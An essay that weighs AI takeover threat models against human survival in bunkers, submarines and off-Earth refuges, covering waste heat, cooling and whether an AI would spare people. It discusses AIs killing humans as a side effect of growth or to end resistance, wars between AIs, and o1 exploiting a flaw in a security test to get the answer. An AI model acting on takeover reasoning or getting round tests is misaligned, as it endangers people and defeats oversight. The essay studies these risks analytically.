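If the growth did end, how long the damage to the surface lasted would depend on its cause. Carbon dioxide would keep the planet warm for thousands of years. Waste heat, including heat from fusion, would stop being produced when the machines stopped. The air and the upper ocean would then cool over several years, although the deep ocean might take a century. A well-stocked group could therefore, in principle, outlast the waste heat if the AI economy collapsed early enough.

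### Growth beyond the Earth and off-Earth refuges

An AI could avoid heating the Earth by moving its industry into space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) points out that rockets release heat too, so a data centre in orbit has to run long enough to save more heat than its launch produced. That should not take long. If a rocket burns 400 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it puts into orbit, and the data centre uses 50 watts per kilogram, it would make up for the launch in about three months. Cooling the data centre would be harder than on Earth, because heat can leave it only as radiation in a vacuum.

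Far more energy is available away from the Earth. The Sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, and less than half a billionth of that reaches our planet. Do the Math calculates that energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would equal the Sun's output within 1,400 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would in theory reach that level in about 44 years, though journeys of months or years between the planets would slow the later stages.

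Industry in space could still harm the Earth by blocking its sunlight. A swarm of solar collectors that blocked a tenth of the light would cool the planet by about 7°C, and one that blocked nearly all of it would freeze the oceans. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that an AI could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight using less than a billionth of its resources, but it would do so only if its goals gave it a reason to.

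A refuge on the Moon or Mars would be safe from heat and land clearance on Earth. But it would need closed life support from the first day, and no crew has yet kept such a system running for long without outside supplies. If an AI took control, deliveries from Earth would stop. Even if a colony no longer needed deliveries, the AI could mine the rock beneath it and collect the sunlight that reached it.

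It is possible to estimate how much time a better location would buy. If a refuge can tolerate $F$ times as much industrial growth as another, and the economy doubles every $T_d$ years, its occupants gain

$$T_d \log_2 F$$

years. At 2 per cent growth, a site that could tolerate ten times as much growth would gain 116 years, but with yearly doublings it would gain little more than three. A space colony that stayed livable until the AI used the Sun's entire output would outlast the 48°C mark on Earth by about 32 doublings.

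Extra time could save the occupants if the growth stops, but it only postpones their deaths if the growth never does. If the growth had a 5 per cent chance each year of ending for some other reason, three extra years would give the occupants a 14 per cent chance of surviving until it ended, and 32 would give them about 80 per cent.

The only way to get further away would be to leave for another star. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 420 years to reach the nearest one, and its crew would have to maintain all their machinery on the way. Nachtrieb and Smith show that an economy that grows by reaching new stars cannot keep up its growth rate forever, because it would eventually have to expand faster than light. If an AI economy doubled every year, it would reach that limit a little over four light years from the Sun, which is about the distance to the nearest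 star. Slower growth from then on would not protect the crew, because machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could set out 370 years after the ship and still arrive first.

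## Could a bunker or submarine stay cool on a much hotter Earth?

A bunker 100 metres down could stay cool for decades beneath a surface too hot for people, and a submarine in deep water could probably do the same. Heat from above travels very slowly through rock, but heat from the occupants and their machines is a much harder problem, especially if they grow food under lamps.

### How much heat people can bear

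A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat. A 65 kg person who could not lose this heat would warm by about 1.6°C an hour and reach the body temperature of heat stroke, a little over 40°C, in about two hours.

When the air is hotter than their skin, people can cool themselves only by evaporating sweat, which works poorly in humid air. Wet-bulb temperature combines heat and humidity to show whether sweating can still work. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* defines it as the temperature to which evaporation can cool the air. The best-known limit comes from Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, who proposed in 2010 that people could not survive more than six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, about the temperature of hot skin. They estimated that some places would pass this limit every year if the world warmed by 5 to 7°C.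 According to later climate models, the Persian Gulf and South Asia might pass it occasionally after 3 to 4°C of warming.

Laboratory trials suggest that the true limit is lower than the theoretical 35°C. Researchers at Penn State found that young, healthy people could no longer keep their body temperature steady at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31°C in humid air, or 25 to 28°C in hot, dry air. Their paper, *Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022), was the first to compare the theoretical limit with measurements of people.

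These trials made the air hotter or more humid in steps, so they could not show what happens to someone who stays in the same conditions all day. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) first used the step method on 12 volunteers and found an average wet-bulb limit of about 32.3°C. The volunteers then spent up to nine hours in conditions slightly above and below their own limits. At about 33.7°C, their body temperatures rose continuously, at a rate that would have caused heat stroke within ten hours. At about 30.9°C, their body temperatures still rose, but heat stroke would have taken more than a day. Many of the volunteers could not finish the hotter sessions, which were held at 42°C and 57 per cent humidity, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*.

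Other researchers think the step method underestimates how much heat people can tolerate. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits*, compared raising the humidity every five minutes with raising it every hour. The fast method gave a limit about 3.5°C lower, apparently because the body had no time to settle after each step. Longer sessions in constant conditions agreed with the slow method. *Critical Environmental Limits* reports that 36 young adults sat through eight-hour sessions in five conditions supposedly beyond their limits, including 40°C at 55 per cent humidity. Their body temperatures peaked at 38.2°C on average.

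This disagreement matters less for a refuge than for a heatwave. In the eight-hour trial, people counted as being in balance if their body temperature rose by no more than 0.1°C an hour. At that rate, it would rise 2.4°C in a day. People in a refuge would also have to work, sleep and care for children in the same air for years. In *Maximal skin wettedness as a function of environment and metabolic rate*, older adults at rest reached their limits at average wet-bulb temperatures between 24 and 30°C, depending on the mix of heat and humidity.

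Even young people who are used to heat can tolerate 35°C for only a short time. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure*, kept seated volunteers at 32 or 33°C for eight hours, but some sessions at 34 and 35°C lasted only 2.8 hours. Cheng, McCahon and colleagues, in *Human physiology at the upper limit of extreme heat exposure*, trained volunteers in the heat for a week, then tested them in three combinations of temperature and humidity, all with a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. They projected that heat stroke would occur about four hours sooner at 54°C and 26 per cent humidity than at 38°C and 81 per cent.

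Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, argues that no single number, including the wet-bulb figure, can mark the limit, because the limit also depends on air movement, clothing, activity and radiant heat. A fan might therefore make a stuffy bunker bearable. But in a computer model described in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, people doing very little could not keep cool for six hours in air of 50°C or more, however dry it was.

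A sensible target for a refuge would be 28°C at 60 per cent humidity, a wet-bulb temperature of about 22°C. To keep the air that dry, the refuge would have to condense the water vapour from its occupants' sweat. If a person shed all 100 watts of their body heat by sweating, they would add 3.6 kg of vapour to the air each day, and condensing it would release the same amount of heat.

### How slowly heat travels through rock

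The heat of a large AI economy could make the whole surface deadly, but it would reach a deep bunker very late. The distance that a temperature change spreads through rock in a time $t$ is roughly

$$L = \sqrt{\kappa t}$$

where $\kappa$ is the rock's thermal diffusivity, typically about $10^{-6}$ square metres per second. This gives 6 metres in a year, 18 in ten years, 56 in a century and 180 in a millennium. If the surface suddenly became hotter and stayed that way, rock at this distance would have warmed by about half as much. At four times the distance, it would have warmed by less than 1 per cent as much.

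A basement 3 metres down would have little protection, since half of the surface warming would reach it within three or four months. If the surface were 48°C hotter than today, rock 100 metres down would warm by only 0.2°C in the first 20 years, but by about 7°C after 80 years and 23°C after 320. If the extreme heat ended after ten years, the rock at that depth would warm by at most about 1.4°C, reaching that peak roughly 50 years later.

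These times assume solid rock. Shafts, cables and air ducts carry heat down faster, and so does water seeping through cracks.

A deeper bunker is better protected from the surface, but the rock around it is hotter. Turchin and Green note that rock warms by about 25°C per kilometre of depth, and they consider bunkers deeper than a kilometre extremely difficult because the surrounding rock could be at 40°C or more. Where the surface averages 10°C today, the rock is at about 12.5°C at 100 metres and 22.5°C at 500 metres. If the target temperature inside is 28°C, the bunker's walls could warm by about 15°C at 100 metres but only 5 or 6°C at 500 metres.

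### The refuge's own heat

Rock that keeps the surface heat out also keeps the refuge's heat in. Picture a spherical hall of radius $r$ whose walls are $\Delta T$ warmer than the rock far away. Once the temperatures around it have settled, it loses heat at the rate

$$Q = 4\pi k r\,\Delta T$$

where $k$ is how well the rock conducts heat, about 3 watts per metre per degree. With a radius of 50 metres and walls 15°C warmer than the rock, this is only about 28 kilowatts. That equals the body heat of 280 people, or the power for lamps to grow food for about five at 6 kilowatts each, the most efficient estimate. At 10 kilowatts each, it would feed fewer than three.

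The rock absorbs heat faster while it is still warming up. The table shows how much constant heat the same hall could release before its walls warmed by 15°C. The middle column assumes one kilowatt per person, a round guess, for body heat, lights, kitchens and machines to recycle air and water.

| Length of stay | Constant heat | People on stored food (1 kW each) | People on food grown under lamps (10 kW each) |
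|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 245 kW | 245 | 24 |
| 10 years | 94 kW | 94 | 9 |
| 100 years | 47 kW | 47 | 4 |
| No limit | 28 kW | 28 | 2 |

So almost a hundred people with stored food could spend ten years in this hall without any cooling system. But the hall would have a volume of about half a million cubic metres, or 200 Olympic swimming pools. A more realistic room for a hundred people might have a radius of 10 metres. The same 100 kilowatts of heat would warm its walls by 15°C in about three days.

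A refuge's shape matters more for cooling than its volume. Heat escapes from a long tunnel along its whole length, so a tunnel 4 metres wide and about 900 metres long could release 100 kilowatts for ten years with only about a fortieth of the large hall's volume. Old mines already have kilometres of tunnels, which is a point in favour of Hanson's idea of hiding a refuge in one. The occupants would need to spread their machines along the tunnels or blow warm air through them, because heat released in one room would stay near that room.

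### Tests in mine refuge chambers

Engineers have measured this problem in small sealed shelters. Since 2008, American regulators have required coal mines to provide refuge chambers with 96 hours of breathable air for trapped miners. The apparent temperature inside, another combined measure of heat and humidity, must not exceed 35°C.

In *Temperature and Humidity Tests for Mobile Refuge Alternatives*, researchers from the US government's institute for workplace safety, NIOSH, describe tests of three chambers underground. They used devices that gave off heat and moisture in place of miners. After four days, the results were:

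| Chamber | Rise in air temperature | Humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, 6 people | 7.7°C | 95% |
| Tent, 23 people | 9.4°C | 94% |
| Tent, 10 people | 10.5°C | 88% |

In a mine at 13°C, air in the smaller tent would reach about 24°C, which would be damp but safe. Air in a warm mine starts much closer to the limit. In another NIOSH test, 12 simulated miners heated the air in a chamber by about 15°C, to roughly 39°C, and the apparent temperature exceeded the limit. The researchers expected six miners to heat it by half as much, to about 32°C, which would still exceed the limit at 54 per cent humidity or more. They concluded that such a mine would need cooled chambers or fewer people in each one.

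The 35°C limit seems cautious enough for four days. *Prediction of human core temperature rise and moisture loss in refuge alternatives* used simulated occupants, since testing real ones would be dangerous, and found that the limit protects miners who have plenty of water. But miners don't have to live at that limit for years, and a water ration for four days of heavy sweating would be far too small for a long stay.

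NIOSH also tried several ways to cool the chambers. *Heat mitigation for underground coal mine refuge alternatives* lists a battery-powered air conditioner, very cold stored air, and conditioned air sent down a borehole. The borehole supply kept the apparent temperature in a 60-person chamber at or below 25°C while the outside air was between 10 and 24°C. The borehole is the simplest solution for a mine, but on a much hotter Earth the machinery at the surface would first have to cool the air by tens of degrees.

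These chambers heat up more than a roomy bunker would, because they pack people tightly together and the heat has to pass through a tent or steel wall and the mine air before it reaches the rock. But the tests support the calculation's main point that the same shelter can be safe in cool surroundings and deadly in surroundings only ten degrees warmer.

### Pipes, groundwater and ice

Baum and colleagues proposed several ways to remove heat from an underground refuge. Pipes could spread the heat through more of the surrounding rock, flowing groundwater could carry it away, or the refuge could be built inside a glacier. All three would help, but each works less well as the surroundings warm.

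A refuge that grew all the food for 100 people under lamps would need to remove about a megawatt of heat. A borehole 20 cm wide, filled with water 15°C warmer than the rock, sheds about 50 watts per metre after ten years. The refuge would need roughly 20 km of boreholes, spaced tens of metres apart so that they did not heat one another. This is a large drilling project, but an ordinary one for a mining company. After a century the boreholes would shed about a sixth less heat, even if they were too far apart to warm one another. They would stop removing heat once heat from the surface had warmed the rock to the temperature of the water.

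Groundwater can carry away much more heat because it keeps moving. A flow of 24 litres a second could remove a megawatt while warming by 10°C. But shallow groundwater is roughly at the average surface temperature of the place where it fell as rain, so new water would arrive hotter each decade. The supply might also stop, because an AI economy could use the same water to cool its factories. Warm water coming out of a spring would also be a sign that somebody was living underground.

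Ice absorbs a great deal of heat as it melts. A megawatt of heat would melt about 95,000 tonnes a year, leaving a cubic hole 47 metres on a side. A refuge for 100 people living on stored food would melt a tenth as much. The refuge would have to pump out the meltwater and keep its rooms from collapsing, because ice flows under pressure, as Turchin and Green point out. A hotter climate would also melt the glacier from above. If the surface gained a steady 100 watts per square metre, it would lose about 10 metres of ice a year. At that rate, a glacier 100 metres thick would be gone in ten years, while 3 km of Antarctic ice would take about three centuries.

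The power supply also adds heat. A reactor that generates a megawatt of electricity usually gives off about two more megawatts as waste heat. But a reactor can run much hotter than living quarters, so its cooling pipes can be far warmer than the surrounding rock and need less length for each kilowatt of heat they remove.

### Pumping heat to a hotter place

Rock, water and ice are all passive ways to cool a refuge, and they work only if the surroundings are colder than the people. A heat pump, the machine inside every refrigerator, removes that restriction by using power to move heat from a cool place to a hot one. The power it needs is

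$$W = \frac{Q\,(T_h - T_c)}{\eta\,T_c}$$

where $Q$ is the heat removed, $T_c$ and $T_h$ are the temperatures of its cold and hot sides in kelvin, and $\eta$ is its efficiency compared with an ideal machine. If the surface were 48°C hotter than today, its average temperature would be about 63°C. A heat pump with a cold side at 15°C and a hot side at 75°C could still release heat there. At half the ideal efficiency, it would need about 0.4 kilowatts for each kilowatt removed.

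A refuge housing a hundred people on stored food would need about 40 kilowatts of power to remove 100 kilowatts of heat. Cooling a megawatt of crop lamps would take another 400 kilowatts. A reactor could supply this, so physics does not prevent people from living under an extremely hot surface.

This solution's weakness is its machinery. Large heat exchangers on the surface need fans, clean metal and working valves. Other machines might clear the site for solar panels, and the warm exhaust could reveal the refuge to anyone looking for it. Repairs would also be dangerous, because nobody could work for long in air at 63°C without a cooled suit, which would itself need maintenance.

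Heat pumps can also help without a link to the surface. If they raised the water in the buried pipes to 60°C, each metre of pipe would shed about three times as much heat. Allowing for the power the pumps use, the refuge would need about 8 km of boreholes instead of 20. All the equipment would stay underground, where people could repair it in comfort. For a stay of a few decades, this looks like the best arrangement.

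The more heat the refuge made, the more urgent a breakdown would be. In the hall with a 50-metre radius, 100 kilowatts of heat would take more than eight years to warm the walls by 15°C, but a megawatt would take less than three weeks. The occupants could turn off the lamps to reduce the heat during repairs, but they would soon lose the crops and any oxygen the plants were making.

### Submarines in a warming sea

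A submarine can shed its own heat much more easily than a bunker, because seawater carries it away. Turchin and Green put the oceans' average temperature at about 6°C and argue that the water would stay cold enough for survival for many years after a brief period of extreme warming.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose an AI economy released $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts, as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and all of it went into the oceans. Their mass is about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ kg, and a kilogram of seawater takes about 4,000 joules to warm by one degree. In a year, or $3.16 \times 10^7$ seconds, the average warming would be

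$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{17} \times 3.16 \times 10^{7}}{1.4 \times 10^{21} \times 4{,}000} \approx 0.7\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

At that rate, the average would take more than 30 years to reach 30°C, the temperature of warm tropical seas today, where submarines already operate. The real average would rise more slowly because a hotter surface would radiate much of the heat into space.

Most of the heat would stay near the surface of the sea, because warm water floats on colder water. If all of it stayed in the upper 100 metres, that layer would warm by about 25°C in the first year, before radiation to space slowed the rise. A submarine would have to stay below the hot layer, and its crew could no longer come up to make repairs in the open air.

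Deeper water would warm much more slowly. Ocean mixing spreads heat downwards roughly as rock conducts it, but perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast. On those assumptions, water at 300 metres would take about 30 to 300 years to warm half as much as the surface. Currents could carry heat down sooner in some places. The Soviet submarine *Komsomolets* could dive to 1,250 metres, where the same warming would take at least several centuries.

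Warmer seawater would also make the reactor slightly less efficient and the air conditioning work harder, but neither problem would be serious for a long time. The deep ocean would provide the crew with cooling and water but very little food, which is the larger problem.

### Whether heat, food or parts fail first

The table compares refuges in a scenario where an AI economy keeps growing but the AIs do not search for the refuges. The tunnels are the 900 metres described above and hold 100 people.

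| Refuge | What probably fails first | When |
|---|---|---|
| Basement shelter | Food and water | Days to weeks |
| Missile submarine with today's stores | Food | 3 to 7 months |
| Submarine filled with supplies | Supplies, or parts that need a dockyard | 3 to 5 years |
| Tunnels at 100 metres, with ten years' food | Food | 10 years |
| The same tunnels with a megawatt of crop lamps and no other cooling | Heat | About 3 days |
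| The same tunnels with lamps, heat pumps and 8 km of boreholes | Spare parts | Probably within decades |

Heat is the first limit on survival only in refuges that grow food under lamps without a good way to remove the heat. A diet based on bacteria and synthetic fats would ease the problem considerably, because producing it takes only 1.1 to 1.7 kilowatts per person. For most other refuges, the heat outside matters because it prevents people from leaving. If energy use doubled every year, a group whose food ran out after ten years might still find land near the poles cool enough to live on, but probably for no more than another three years. The bunker itself would still be cool but would have no food left.

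Even if a group solved the problems of food and spare parts, heat would become a problem again much later. If the surface stayed 48°C hotter, rock 100 metres down would reach 28°C after about 160 years, and rock 300 metres down after about 900. From then on, the refuge would need a heat pump to lose heat to the ground, and the pump would need more power as the rock grew hotter.

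## Would an AI leave room for the people in refuges?

An AI that controlled the world could keep people alive with a tiny share of its resources, but researchers disagree about whether it would. If it did, most people would not need a refuge. A refuge could change the outcome mainly if the AI never gets full control, or if its industry stops growing or leaves Earth before the occupants run out of supplies.

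### The price of keeping people alive

In Redwood Research's 2025 notes on deaths from an AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt thinks an AI economy's growth would kill everyone if AIs held effectively all power and had no reason to keep people alive. But he thinks saving people would probably delay that growth by less than a month, so even a very weak reason might be enough for AIs to do it.

A delay costs something because the universe is expanding and galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. Toby Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would then cost an AI

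$$\frac{1}{12 \times 5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-11}$$

of everything it could ever reach, or about one part in 60 billion. This fits Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar range in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about 100 dollars, and he pointed out that people would be willing to spend more than that on many goals, such as helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. He still thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

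These fractions are small because they compare the resources needed to spare people with everything an AI might eventually own. Early on, sparing people would take a much larger share. At 10 kilowatts per person, growing food under lamps for 8.2 billion people would take about $8 \times 10^{13}$ watts, four times all the energy people use today. An AI economy ten times the size of today's would have to use 40 per cent of its energy on this, while one that used the Sun's entire output would need about one part in five trillion. Leaving farmland alone would be less of a burden at first, but the AI would have to give up the land.

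Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight motive might boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping people in shelters. Preserving the Earth would cost it more, but still very little. The cheapest option would be to scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. (He counts this as death if the people would not have agreed to it.)

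### How the estimate depends on motive

Greenblatt guesses that if AIs took over, about half of all people would die, and the chance of extinction within 300 years would be about 25 per cent. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. The table shows how he divides the risk.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
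| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The fight to take and keep control | No figure | 5% |

The first row depends mostly on whether the AI has any motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85 per cent, and the chance that a slight motive would fail at about 20 per cent. It might fail because rival AIs are racing each other, because the AI is too impatient to accept any delay, or because it never gets round to such a tiny priority. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore

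$$0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$$

He then lowers the risk a little further, because the AI might care more strongly or might not want fast growth.

A reader who found the argument reasonable put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With 12 per cent in place of 85, the same multiplication gives about 0.1, so people would nearly always die. The two agree about how much an AI would give up to spare people and about what growth would do otherwise, but disagree about the chance that it would care even slightly, which nobody knows how to measure.

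Greenblatt thinks the motive could come from the AI's own preferences or from trade. For example, an AI might keep people alive because it expects to meet aliens who would pay for them. The reader gave this kind of trade 5 to 10 per cent and the AI's own preferences only 1 per cent. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a more hopeful view of the AI's preferences, suggesting that training on human writing might leave it with roughly the attitude people would have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People might not share power with them, but probably wouldn't let them die out if saving them took almost no resources.

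### Why cheap is not free

Some people argue that the solar system is so large that an AI would have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that a low price is not a reason to pay it. If $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, the planet receives

$$\left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

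of the Sun's light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is about 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger 77 dollars, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

An AI might take the sunlight that people need even if they offered to work in exchange for it. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade saves the stronger country one hour of work in 26 and the weaker country five in 50. But this assumes that the weaker country keeps its land. An AI would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading for people's work if its machines could produce more with that light than people could. After cars arrived, owners sent many horses to slaughter because the horses' work was no longer worth the price of their hay.

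Yudkowsky's argument defeats the claim that an AI would spare the Earth just because space is big. It doesn't defeat Christiano's, which is that an AI might want to spare people a little. Yudkowsky says himself that he is refuting only the narrower claim. He even makes the cost of sparing people look smaller, pointing out that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone going. (That is the energy in the food. Growing it under lamps would take about a hundred times as much.)

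The main disagreement is over what an AI that cared slightly about people would do. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to care about people "in precisely the right way". An AI that had picked up some human values might fill the world with something that satisfied those values better than living people do. In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people evolved, so a very different mind's version of it might be unrecognisable. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares allows that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved copy of them, which he doesn't count as survival.

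Soares is right that caring about humans in general would not guarantee anything for the people now alive. But respect for beings that already exist differs from a taste for human-like things, and an AI with that respect would not want a copy instead. People show both motives when they breed animals to suit themselves and also pay to protect wild species that nobody would have designed. Humans are the only known example of a powerful mind that formed its own values, which is too little evidence for either 85 per cent or 1 per cent.

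### Whether people would resist

Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of humanity, a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny group living like zoo animals, and an 8 per cent chance of something in between. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If one did, he would expect about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent.

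Levin doubts that an AI would kill billions of people merely as a side effect, mainly because people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For the deaths to be only a side effect, the AI would have to care about people enough to take control without killing them, but too little to mind killing them afterwards. Levin thinks few AIs would fall into that range.

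He also argues that defences tend to hold for a while and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses. He compares the outcome to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard.

The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers share one aircraft, while people are spread over a planet. As RAND noted of pandemics, an attack that kills nearly everyone can still leave hundreds of thousands of people alive. Levin also puts extinction and the survival of a tiny group in the same category, even though a refuge is meant to make the difference between them. His point about resistance is stronger, because it gives an AI a reason to kill people regardless of how much land or sunlight they use.

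Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent it. Another commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. Both could be right about AIs of different strengths. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have good reason to fear people, while one with complete control could easily guard them. The danger from resistance would therefore be greatest during and just after the takeover.

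### What sparing would mean for hidden groups

If an AI decided to spare humanity, it would find people in towns and villages much more easily than people in a secret mine. A refuge would add few survivors, and its occupants could be worse off than everyone else.

People in hidden refuges might miss a rescue by an AI. Suppose an AI delayed its growth for a month to move everyone into shelters before the surface became deadly. At the same delay per person, it would wait only about a twentieth of a second for 150 people in a hidden refuge. It could search for them without slowing its factories, but if it cared only slightly about people, it might not search for long.

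They might also look dangerous. A sealed site with a reactor, computers and engineers looks more like an emerging rival than a fishing village does, so Jebari's well-equipped crew would attract more suspicion than Hanson's subsistence farmers. One commenter on *is it time to talk about ai doomsday prepping yet* thinks bunkers probably wouldn't work, but that a few people with stone tools in a remote forest might go unnoticed for some time. In the discussion of *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, another commenter objects that being harmless isn't enough, and that people would have to be valuable to the AI or take more resources to kill than they use up. This objection becomes stronger as an AI economy grows, because even a remote forest takes up land that could hold solar panels.

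The occupants of a refuge couldn't tell whether an offer of safety over the radio was honest. Hiding would make sense while people were still fighting the AI and might win. But once the AI had full control and its industry was still growing, hiding would only postpone the occupants' deaths. They would then have little to lose by accepting, apart from the years they could still live on their stores. So a refuge would need a good receiver and a way to announce itself, as well as secrecy.

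### A takeover that fails partway

Of the 24 percentage points of extinction risk in Greenblatt's table, 15 come from industrial growth, and in those scenarios a refuge on Earth could only delay extinction. The other nine involve an AI that has already taken control and could keep looking for survivors. The scenarios that favor a refuge are therefore mostly those in which no AI ever gains complete control.

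Greenblatt warns that failed attempts could also kill many people. If there were many rogue AIs, at least one would be more likely to gain from causing mass deaths, for instance by releasing a pandemic. A commenter on Soares's post similarly suggests that the first AI to try to destroy humanity might not be able to.

For a refuge to save humanity after such an attack, all of the following would have to be true:

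- The AI loses, either because people shut it down or because it has killed the workers who kept its power and repairs going.
- The damage it caused fades before the refuge runs out of supplies.
- The survivors outside are too few or too disorganised to recover by themselves.
- No other AI tries again while the survivors are still weak.

The last condition might be easier to meet than it looks, because a collapse that killed most engineers would also stop the production of advanced chips, and it could take centuries before anyone could build another dangerous AI. Existing machines would be a more immediate problem. Most power grids would fail within days or weeks without staff, but a data centre with its own solar panels and a few repair robots might run for several years. People in a refuge might need more than a year's food to outlast it, and ten years' worth would probably be enough.

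As in an ordinary pandemic, the third condition is the hardest to meet, because isolated villages and islands would probably survive too. If the attack reached even those, a crew already sealed inside a refuge with its own filters would have the best chance of surviving.

### Wars involving AI

In a long war between people and an AI, the useful refuges would be ordinary shelters near power stations, hospitals and factories. If Levin is right that defences fail suddenly, keeping the workers at these sites alive could postpone or prevent the failure. This would work only if the human side could still produce food, electricity and weapons, had AI systems it could trust, and the war ended before the shelters ran out of supplies. Swiss shelters, for example, are planned for stays of a few days at most. A remote bunker for 150 people would contribute nothing to the fighting, but it could preserve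 a small group if both sides destroyed each other.

War between AIs could be even more dangerous. Christiano considers it the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A lead of a few days hardly changes the total resources that AIs will eventually have, but it can decide which AI gets most of them. An AI at war might therefore take people's land and energy even if it would have spared them in peacetime. Greenblatt also argues that a slight motive to spare people would not be enough in some cases, including an industrial race among AIs that cannot coordinate.

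In such a war, a refuge could keep people alive until sparing them no longer took a large share of the winner's resources. The war would have to end while the occupants were still alive, and the winner would have to care about people at least slightly. Suppose the fighting lasted five years and the AI economy doubled every year. It would be 32 times as large at the end, with enough solar panels to cover an area equal to the world's cropland. Most people outside might have starved by then, but a group that started with ten years' food would still have half of it left. The group would then have to trust the winner enough to come out.

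### Growth that stops or leaves the Earth

People in a refuge could also survive if the AI economy stopped growing early. If it stopped at ten times today's energy use, they could farm land the machines weren't using. At a thousand times, its waste heat would make much of the tropics deadly. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow from the first level to the second in less than seven years, so growth would have to stop at a lucky time or have a low natural limit. The AI would also have to tolerate people living next to its machines.

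Yudkowsky thinks such a stop is unlikely. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods and lived quietly on a one-kilowatt solar panel, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. His example of AIs becoming more persistent is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. During a security test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This shows persistence within one task, which is very different from wanting all the Sun's energy.

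The argument about OpenAI also applies only while the company exists and can build what it likes. An AI that had taken over could prevent anyone from building a more ambitious successor, and might then be content with very little. Yudkowsky answers that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to serve it. Greenblatt thinks some AIs might dislike change and not want to expand quickly. But if several AIs shared power, one that wanted to expand would do so unless the others agreed to stop it or fought it.

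The remaining possibility is that an AI uses the Earth to build its first rockets and factories, then moves its industry to the asteroids and the inner planets, where it would have more sunlight and material. People in a refuge could survive the years of mining and launches. Afterwards, they would need enough soil, water and breathable air to farm, and the machines would have to stay away.

The survivors would also need sunlight. If the AI's energy use kept doubling every year, its solar collectors might start to cool the Earth about 40 years after the growth began. If the machines had left Earth ten years into that growth, the survivors would have about 30 years of normal daylight after the departure. After that, their survival would depend on whether the AI cared enough to leave a gap between its collectors for sunlight to reach the Earth.
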